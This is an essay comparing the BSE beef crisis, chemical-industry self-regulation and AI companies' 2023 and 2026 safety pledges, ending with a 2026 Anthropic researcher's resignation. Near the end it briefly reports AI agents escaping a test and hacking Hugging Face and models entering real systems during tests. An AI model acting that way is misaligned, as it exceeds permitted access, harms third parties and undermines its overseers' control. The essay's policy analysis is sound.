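Ministers had recently seen the effects of a blunt warning. In December 1988 a junior health minister, Edwina Currie, said that most of the country's egg production was infected with salmonella. Egg sales collapsed, and Currie resigned within two weeks.

After the cat's diagnosis, several education authorities took beef off school menus. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras. The Chief Medical Officer, Donald Acheson, announced that "beef can be eaten safely by everyone, both adults and children". These public reassurances left out Southwood's warning about what would follow if the experts were wrong and the condition about slaughterhouses.

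The reassurance appeared to help beef sales recover. Sales fell by 20% in that scare but recovered within nine months, The Independent reported. They fell again, by 17%, before Christmas 1995, after a leading neuropathologist said he wouldn't eat beefburgers. Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told a television interviewer that there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale. By February sales had begun to recover.

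The photograph of Gummer with the burger was decent evidence that he believed what he was saying, because a minister who secretly thought beef was dangerous would be unlikely to feed it to his own child. But he knew only what his advisers had told him, so the photograph was no evidence that he was right. Similarly, if an AI researcher puts their savings into the company's shares or lets their children use its chatbot, this helps outsiders judge whether the researcher is sincere, but they also need to know whether the researcher is right.

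### The announcement of 20 March 1996

Early in 1996 a surveillance unit in Edinburgh identified ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disease that mostly strikes people in their sixties. All ten patients were under 42, and their brains showed a pattern that the unit hadn't seen before. SEAC concluded that exposure to BSE before the offal ban was "the most likely explanation at present". On 20 March Dorrell reported this to the House of Commons, less than four months after he had ruled out any conceivable risk.

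Some local authorities banned beef from schools the next day, and within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef. Several sets of figures show what happened to sales:

- British households bought 19,561 tonnes of beef in the four weeks to 10 March and 15,893 tonnes in the four weeks to 22 September, a fall of 19%, according to survey figures that a minister gave Parliament (Hansard (1996) printed the answer). The average price per kilogram had gone down slightly, so shoppers weren't reacting to dearer beef.
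- Over the whole year, Britons ate 740,000 tons, compared with 901,000 in 1995, as The Independent reported. That is a fall of 18%.
- Demand for British beef and beef products fell by 36% in the first twelve months, according to a government-commissioned study covered in Farmers Weekly's *BSE crisis cost 1bn in first year*. This figure is probably higher because it includes lost exports. The study put the net loss to the economy at between £740 million and £980 million.

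The new disease, variant CJD, turned out to be much rarer than many scientists had feared in 1996. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000. By February 2025 the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit (2025) had recorded 178 deaths in the United Kingdom, 123 of them confirmed by examining the brain and 55 probable. No known patients were still alive.

### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

A new government set up a public inquiry in 1998 under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. The inquiry took nearly three years, cost £26 million and produced a report of about 4,000 pages, which ministers presented to Parliament on 26 October 2000.

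The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) stated that "The Government did not lie to the public about BSE," though many readers had expected to learn of a cover-up. Ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake. It also rejected the suspicion that the agriculture ministry had a policy of favoring farmers over consumers, and thought most of those who dealt with BSE before March 1996 deserved credit for their work.

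The BSE Inquiry also found that officials hadn't concealed the accumulating evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie, but hadn't told people that experts now thought transmission to humans more likely than before. A specialist may have been able to find enough published evidence to become worried, while an ordinary shopper had no idea that anything had changed. Some official statements also left out that beef was safe only if the precautions worked, so listeners took them to mean that BSE couldn't infect people at all. The inquiry considered this false impression a significant reason why the public felt betrayed in 1996.

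The reassurance probably also made beef more dangerous. The inquiry found that the possible risk to humans had not been explained to the people who carried out and enforced the precautions, and that the widespread belief that there was no danger made enforcement less rigorous. A slaughterhouse worker who had heard the Chief Medical Officer say that beef was safe for everyone would have had little reason to make sure the whole spinal cord was removed. When an AI company tells the public that its models are safe, the engineers who run its safeguards hear this too, and may become less careful.

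The inquiry also criticised the scientists. SEAC's chairman, John Pattison, had written in a letter that the committee had "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a commentary, agreed with the inquiry that SEAC should have advised the government without appearing to support the beef market. Ministers had almost handed policy over to the committee, whose members then had a public position to defend. The commentary also noted that the inquiry faulted both Acheson and his successor, Kenneth Calman, for giving the impression that eating beef carried no risk. The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* blamed the closed system of advice, which gave outside researchers no chance to find mistakes.

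Some scholars think Phillips was too kind. In *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance* (2005), Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone argued that the ministry let the interests of the beef trade influence its policy, then presented that policy as dictated by science alone. The ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers, and an official can favour one without lying or following a policy to do so. But the inquiry had access to the files and questioned the officials in public, so its finding on lying deserves considerable weight.

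If that finding is right, it isn't enough for outsiders to ask whether an institution is sincere. British officials said roughly what they believed, but they were overconfident, left out the conditions, and didn't tell the public when the experts' view changed.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to build

The psychologist Paul Slovic had described the pattern in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), three years before Dorrell's announcement. Slovic asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes and to rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad items affected trust far more than the good ones. The only good item that had much effect described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

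Slovic offered several reasons for this asymmetry. An accident is a definite event with a date, whereas a day of safe operation is hardly an event. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible. Once they distrust an institution, they tend to avoid dealing with it, so they miss evidence that might change their minds.

Some of the asymmetry may simply be sound reasoning. Suppose a shopper thinks there is an 80% chance that the government faithfully passes on what its experts know. When a faithful government calls a food perfectly safe, the food turns out to be deadly 1% of the time. When an unfaithful one does, it turns out to be deadly 10% of the time. If nothing bad happens, the shopper's estimate becomes

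(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.792 / 0.972 ≈ 81%.

If people die, it becomes

(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.028 ≈ 29%.

A quiet year raises the estimate by only one percentage point, because it is likely whether or not the government is faithful, while a disaster lowers the estimate by 51 points. Five quiet years in a row would raise it only to 87%, and a disaster after that would still cut it to 39%.

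Now suppose the government says the food is probably safe but the experts could be wrong. Suppose also that a disaster follows 5% of such statements when the government is faithful. With the other figures unchanged, a disaster lowers the shopper's estimate from 80% to 67% instead of 29%, and a quiet year still raises it to 81%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that Acheson and Dorrell gained very little credibility by being so definite and risked losing a great deal.

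Each time ministers declared beef safe, more families relied on their word, and it became more embarrassing to take it back. A minister who wanted to issue a cautious warning in 1994 would have had to explain what was wrong with the statements of 1990. It was easier to wait for proof, which came when young people died.

Slovic's students rated imaginary news, which may not affect people as real news does. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) found the same asymmetry when they surveyed Britons about genetically modified food, but it varied with what people already thought of the technology. An AI company may therefore lose less trust among its admirers than among people who haven't made up their minds. Laughlin's figures suggest that most of the American public is undecided.

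### The disease or the reassurance?

Perhaps the public would have reacted much the same way whatever ministers had said. The government had just announced that an ordinary food had probably given young people an incurable brain disease. Beef consumption also fell sharply in Germany and Italy, which had hardly any BSE and where shoppers hadn't spent years hearing British ministers' reassurances. Fear of the disease seems enough to explain most of the fall in sales.

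But beef sales don't measure trust in the government, since people who believe what it says may also stop eating beef. The Consumers' Association told The Independent a year later that the crisis had set off a wave of distrust in politicians. General polls show little sign of this, partly because trust was already so low. The polling firm MORI found that 11% of Britons trusted government ministers to tell the truth in 1993 and 12% did in 1997, when 63% trusted scientists. The damage was probably narrower than the popular account suggests, and mostly affected trust in what the government said about food and risk. The inquiry itself said the crisis had damaged confidence in official pronouncements about risk.

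The reassurance better explains that narrower loss. Bad news doesn't have to discredit whoever delivers it, as the vaccine experiments showed, and the announcement of March 1996 was quick and frank. It was so damaging because it contradicted what the same government had been saying in December. Still, the two causes worked together, since nobody would have felt betrayed if the beef had turned out to be harmless. There is no way to test how the public would have reacted to more cautious ministers, and the documents and testimony the inquiry relied on can't show how much each cause contributed.

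### The Food Standards Agency

The main remedy was the Food Standards Agency, which the government opened in April 2000, before the inquiry had finished. The agency took over responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry. It answers to Parliament through health ministers and has no duty to promote farming. Its board meets in public, and the law lets it publish the advice it gives to ministers, so a minister can no longer quietly present a probable conclusion as certain.

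The Food Standards Agency's first chairman, the zoologist John Krebs, responded to the Phillips report by promising that the agency would never withhold vital information on food safety risks. Just Food reported that he blamed secrecy and a "reluctance to trust the public" for hampering the work on BSE. In 2001 and 2002 the agency told people that BSE could in theory have got into sheep, that nobody had found it in a British flock, and that it wasn't advising anyone to stop eating lamb. Acheson could have said something very similar about beef in 1990.

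Other parts of government changed more slowly. Ministers published their full response to the inquiry in September 2001, including a chapter on openness, risk and uncertainty (Hansard, 2001). But Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, the scientist on the inquiry's panel, feared that the "same old gang" was running the department that had replaced the agriculture ministry. He told The Independent that the public might not believe what the government was doing.

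The agency comes close to being an independent intermediary. Food companies and the farming department can't stop it publishing, and it has legal powers to inspect, so it doesn't need their goodwill for access. But it depends on public money, and health ministers appoint most of its board. In 2010 a new government took nutrition policy in England away from it, along with much of its work on labelling.

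*Food and You 2*, a survey the agency itself has commissioned since 2020, has typically found that about seven in ten people with some knowledge of the agency say they trust it to make sure food is safe. That figure excludes people who have never heard of the agency, and there is no comparable figure for the old ministry. By 2020, a generation had also grown up since the worst of the BSE deaths. Some of the trust may come from the agency's open meetings and published advice, and some from twenty years without anything as bad as BSE.

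## Pledges to the White House, 2023 and 2026

In 2023 no American agency could inspect AI companies and publish what it found, as the Food Standards Agency can with British food companies, so President Biden's White House asked the companies for promises. Seven made them that July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

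All 16 signed essentially the same eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out:

1. Have staff and outside experts try to make new models misbehave before release (red-teaming).
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
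5. Help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can and can't do, including the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) stated that companies had a duty to "earn the people's trust" and listed the last four commitments under the heading "Earning the Public's Trust". Of those four, only the sixth commitment helps people much in judging whether a company is careful. A cancer project, for example, may earn a company gratitude, but a careless company can run one too.

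Officials called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding rules. In the July version, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and every other model then in use.

### Scoring the promises

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had met the criteria, and 0 otherwise.

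The researchers used blog posts, technical reports, company policies and other documents available by the end of 2024, and ran an AI search tool to find any they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

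Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. No other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

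Companies did best on promises that were easy or good for business. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing safety practices, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share nonpublic information with the government. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also advertising, while only five published evaluations of severe safety risks. No company received the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

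The commitment on watermarking and similar measures had the highest average score, 92%, but this figure is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks by default. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average across all companies and commitments falls to about 46%.

The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights. The 16 companies together earned eight of 48 possible points across three indicators. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two each, and Amazon and Google one each. The other 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

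### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no company document good enough to earn the point. The company may have done nothing, or it may have excellent security that it doesn't describe in public, and a detailed description could help thieves. Companies had promised to publish evidence of what they did only under the sixth commitment. Some signers hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scoring was harsh on them compared with the scoring for watermarking, where a company with no image models got full marks.

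A score of 1 relies on the company's own account, so it doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although it disbanded its Superalignment team during the scoring period.

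The scores are therefore a good measure of what outsiders can find out, though a poor one of how companies behaved. Four researchers reviewed hundreds of documents and couldn't tell whether 11 of the companies protect their model weights, so a voter or a senator's assistant is unlikely to find out more.

A promise to report would make silence much more informative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that a company guards its weights well. Nobody has to publish anything, so only 40% of well-guarded companies publish enough to earn a point, along with 5% of badly guarded ones. If the company publishes nothing, the chance that it is well guarded falls to

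(0.60 × 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.36 / 0.74 ≈ 49%.

Now suppose every company has promised to publish a short account of its security within six months. As a result, 95% of well-guarded companies publish one, and still only 5% of badly guarded ones do. After the same silence, the estimate is

(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.41 ≈ 7%.

These numbers are invented, and the second calculation assumes that badly guarded companies can't easily publish a false account. That assumption probably holds only if somebody checks. Wang and colleagues recommended both a report on each commitment, for instance six months after signing, and disclosures that the public can verify. They accepted that full openness about security could undermine it. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose something without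 helping thieves.

By the same reasoning, the zeros for safety evaluations look worse than those for security, because companies had promised to publish the evaluations. However, the pledge excused them from disclosing anything dangerous and didn't cover every model.

### One commitment, phrase by phrase

An auditor with access to the company can check some phrases in the commitment on model weights, but the public can check hardly any.

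| Wording in the 2023 document | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | Almost anyone, but any spending at all would satisfy it |
| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | An auditor with the access logs and a staff list, although the company decides whose job requires access |
| "a robust insider threat detection program" | An auditor could confirm that a program exists, but the text gives no test of "robust" |
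| "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property" | An auditor could compare the two, but a company that guards everything badly would pass |
| "an appropriately secure environment" | Nobody, without a standard for "appropriately" |

A checkable version might promise that by a given date no more than 50 employees will be able to copy the weights, and that an outside auditor will confirm the number twice a year. It could also replace "appropriately secure" with one of the security levels that RAND later defined. Even the original's best phrase, on limiting access, caused trouble. Anthropic did not receive the point for it because its Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to weights.

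The fourth commitment, to reward people who report flaws, is much easier to check because anyone can look for the reward program and try to send in a report. Companies also have good reason to publicize such a program, since it is useless if nobody can find it. A zero here is therefore decent evidence that a company didn't have one. Eight companies scored zero. Salesforce claimed credit for its existing program without saying that it covered its AI systems.

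At the other extreme, the seventh commitment has companies "commit generally" to goals such as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues doubted that such broad promises mean much.

Their study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspected that the first group's usual practices already fit the commitments better. To measure the promises' effect, they would have needed to compare signers with companies that hadn't signed, using a record of what all of them actually did.

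### The chemical industry's promises

Two management scholars had both for the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to industry polls, people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

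The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. The program was compulsory for the association's members, who numbered about 180 by the late 1990s, and was supposed to improve their reputation by improving their safety and environmental performance. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they specified the programs companies had to run, not the results they had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

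Members graded their own progress every year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In theory, a program like this could still work. Executives might be ashamed to report poor progress to their peers, and companies could learn from each other at the association's many workshops. But a dirty company might join to improve its reputation and change nothing, and membership would make it look the same as a clean one.

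King and Lenox could test these theories because American law requires larger factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they belong to a program. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. In 1990, 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care, and by 1996, 160 were. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so they also estimated what each facility would normally emit given its size, its line of business and the year. They then calculated

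relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A company improved if its relative emissions fell from one year to the next.

The companies that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 tended to be larger and better known than the others, and they were dirtier than other companies of their size and type. Over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year after adjusting for size, starting emissions and other differences. This gap was statistically significant, but not when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, a test that depends heavily on the few that joined or left during the period. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and only weak evidence that it made them improve more slowly.

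King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by roughly 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. They suggested that the program may have shifted outside attention to non-members. If so, membership protected companies from pressure that would otherwise have led them to pollute less.

Caution is warranted because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Their accident record may also have improved, which the pollution figures wouldn't show.

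In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for companies choosing whether to join Responsible Care by using facts about each company's other plants. If officials in New Jersey press a company to clean up a plant there, joining becomes less of a burden. If the company joins, its Louisiana plant enters the program too, even though nothing has changed there. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution compared with similar plants outside the program. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants became dirtier by comparison. The method relies on the debatable assumption that companies don't transfer cleaner technology between plants, though they ran statistical checks on it.

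Both studies mostly cover the years before 2002, when Responsible Care had no outside certification. The American Chemistry Council, the trade body, now requires third-party audits and introduces them with "Don't just take our word for it" in *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The Institute had fewer members to watch, and it twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The leading AI companies are also few, but they had no such regulator behind their promises in 2023. They also do not have to report any quantity comparable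 to pounds of arsenic released, so Wang and colleagues had to score documents, whereas King and Lenox could measure pollution.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. December reports list SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk runs both companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledges, were not among the six.

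Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence in AI. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the White House's AI task force, the companies agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent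 board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

The 2026 accord is an improvement on the 2023 pledges. Anyone can tell without a rubric whether a company has an auditor on January 1, provided the company names the firm. The accord also mostly avoids asking companies for things that don't apply to them, although Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Most importantly, someone from outside will be able to inspect each company. A good auditor could read the access logs for the model weights and report whether the company had kept its word, without revealing to thieves how the security works. Brundage had proposed auditors who could vouch for claims in this way.

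But the companies choose their own auditors, and none of the dated commitments gives anyone else a say. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that this matters a great deal. The commitments also set no date for publishing an auditor's findings and, as Stan points out, none for finishing the audit. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly firm on December 31 and never showing anyone the report. A careless company would pay about the same fee as a careful one, so outsiders can infer very little from the hiring alone.

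The minimum standards have the same weakness as the chemical codes. They are internal, so each company can decide how demanding its own minimum should be. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent standards. The promise about the board committee is weaker still, because a company that never holds the meeting can claim it aimed to.

The accord is also nonbinding, so breaking it carries no set penalty, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted. In October, the task force, which is under the director of national intelligence, told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The administration has also considered making the accord legally binding, which may well worry the companies,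 as the threat of binding rules worried chemical firms in the 1980s. But the task force hasn't said what would count as a failure or how it would respond, so the public can't easily hold either side to account.

Policymakers may get more from the accord than anyone else, because they can question the companies in private and perhaps ask to see the audits. Specialists can do little with an unpublished audit, and the public will mostly learn that the companies have hired auditors.

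### Paris and Congress

A second set of promises followed on November 9, 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that signers agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". That phrase has the same problem as "appropriately secure" in the 2023 pledges. The Paris Call also has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it.

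Members of Congress have proposed making such duties law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, so a company could no longer ignore a bad result without consequence. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress had passed none of the three by December 4.

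The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which would then have much less control over who examines them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they wouldn't begin until the middle of 2028.

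## A researcher resigns and says what colleagues say in private

None of the companies' promises to the White House required them to reveal what their own staff think of the danger. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, volunteered that information on September 8, 2026, three weeks before the companies signed the accord, when he resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

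Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". He accused AI companies of understating the danger, though critics often suspect them of exaggerating it.

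Coxon said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. "There" means superintelligence, or AI much smarter than any human. Anthropic's staff want to reach it first because they don't expect anybody else to act responsibly. Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He also thought the companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

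### What his colleagues confirmed

Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

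A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had left the company two weeks earlier and was about to join the evaluator METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) said that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of what they were building. Benton also vouched that Hubinger, his former manager, meant what he said and had worked on these problems for almost a decade.

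The replies support some of Coxon's claims better than others. They are good evidence that safety researchers at Anthropic fear extinction, since Hubinger and Marks were describing their own views and Benton knew many of the other researchers. They are weaker evidence that executives tone down their fears for the press. Marks said senior people worry more, but not that they hide it. Amodei's remark in February that public communication often has to be defensive fits Coxon's claim, though he wasn't talking about extinction. Hubinger seems to disagree at least partly with Coxon about whether Anthropic is acting responsibly.

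Much of the fear was already public. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote two days before Coxon resigned that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Coxon told Time that people only had to look at what the chief executives had said publicly. Still, calling the risk of extinction a priority is much milder than telling strangers there is a one in ten chance that your industry will kill them.

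### What Anthropic said

Anthropic made no official comment at first, but a spokesperson later said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development. That description was more accurate before February. By September, the policy's commitments to delay depended largely on what competitors were doing, and few newspaper readers would have known this.

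The spokesperson's claim about safeguards is weak evidence, since any lab could make it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is more informative because it is embarrassing, and he made it while the company was preparing to sell shares.

In a CNN interview on September 13, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compared Coxon's posts with an essay Amodei had published the day before and found that the two agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

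### Four months and no misconduct

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months. He told Axios that employees' shares vest after six, so he left two months before he would have owned any (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He had little time to get to know the company, although his remarks about private fear also drew on his time at OpenAI. He worked on making models more capable rather than on safety, so he had less expertise in safeguards, but his job also didn't depend on people worrying about safety.

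Coxon still held OpenAI shares and could profit if frightening talk makes AI companies look powerful and valuable. But he suggested a ban on improving models, which would probably cost him money, so the shares are poor evidence of a selfish motive. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements under which former employees could lose shares they already owned if they criticized the company. His criticism at least suggests that the old threat no longer silences everybody.

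More awkwardly for his case, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was judging Anthropic's strategy, not reporting misconduct he had witnessed there.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that the researcher gave no proof and no examples that regulators could act on. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he wasn't blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed nothing private about their practices. They have a point. Helen Toner described particular events when she explained why OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman, and other witnesses later confirmed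 some of them under oath. Nobody could question an unnamed executive in the same way about a fear expressed over lunch.

### Why this warning spread

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views. The post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, according to Lichtenberg, and had 169 million by September 13, about 28 times as many as Leike's. View counts don't show how many people read or believed the posts.

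One possible reason is that Coxon gave up shares he would have received two months later. An insincere researcher looking for attention could have waited for them before resigning. Coxon also couldn't have counted on becoming famous, given how little notice Sharma got. His sacrifice is therefore fairly good evidence that he believed what he was saying but, like John Gummer feeding his daughter a burger, it doesn't show that the belief was right.

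But the sacrifice can't explain most of the early attention, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported the sacrifice on Wednesday. It may have led journalists to treat him more kindly afterwards. Forlini admired him for "putting his money where his mouth is".

Serving staff confirmed Coxon's claim early enough to affect the response. Paddo argues that a resignation is only one person's claim, and that Hubinger and the others turned it into a disclosure. This is plausible, particularly for journalists, who could now quote somebody still responsible for the work. However, the effect of the confirmations can't be separated from the effect of the blunt wording. "AI could kill all humans!" would probably have attracted attention even if Coxon hadn't resigned.

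Coxon's own explanation was "timing", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had also got into real computer systems during tests. Readers who would have found Leike's warning abstract in 2024 now had an example of AI doing something its makers hadn't intended.

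Americans had also turned against data centres. Lichtenberg reported that opposition became the majority view in three separate trackers in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People who disliked the industry for raising their bills may have been more willing to believe that it was dangerous in other ways.

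Sharma doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because he resigned just as opinion was turning. But he wrote about "a whole series of interconnected crises", as Gizmodo reported, and cited a book on CosmoErotic Humanism. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is a better comparison. When he left Google in 2023, he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, close to Hubinger's figure. Hinton gave a similar warning and was far more eminent than Coxon, so the change in circumstances probably mattered a great deal.

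Coxon also had help. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called this "opportunistic media coordination" and said it was normal practice. He did not think anyone involved had expected the result.

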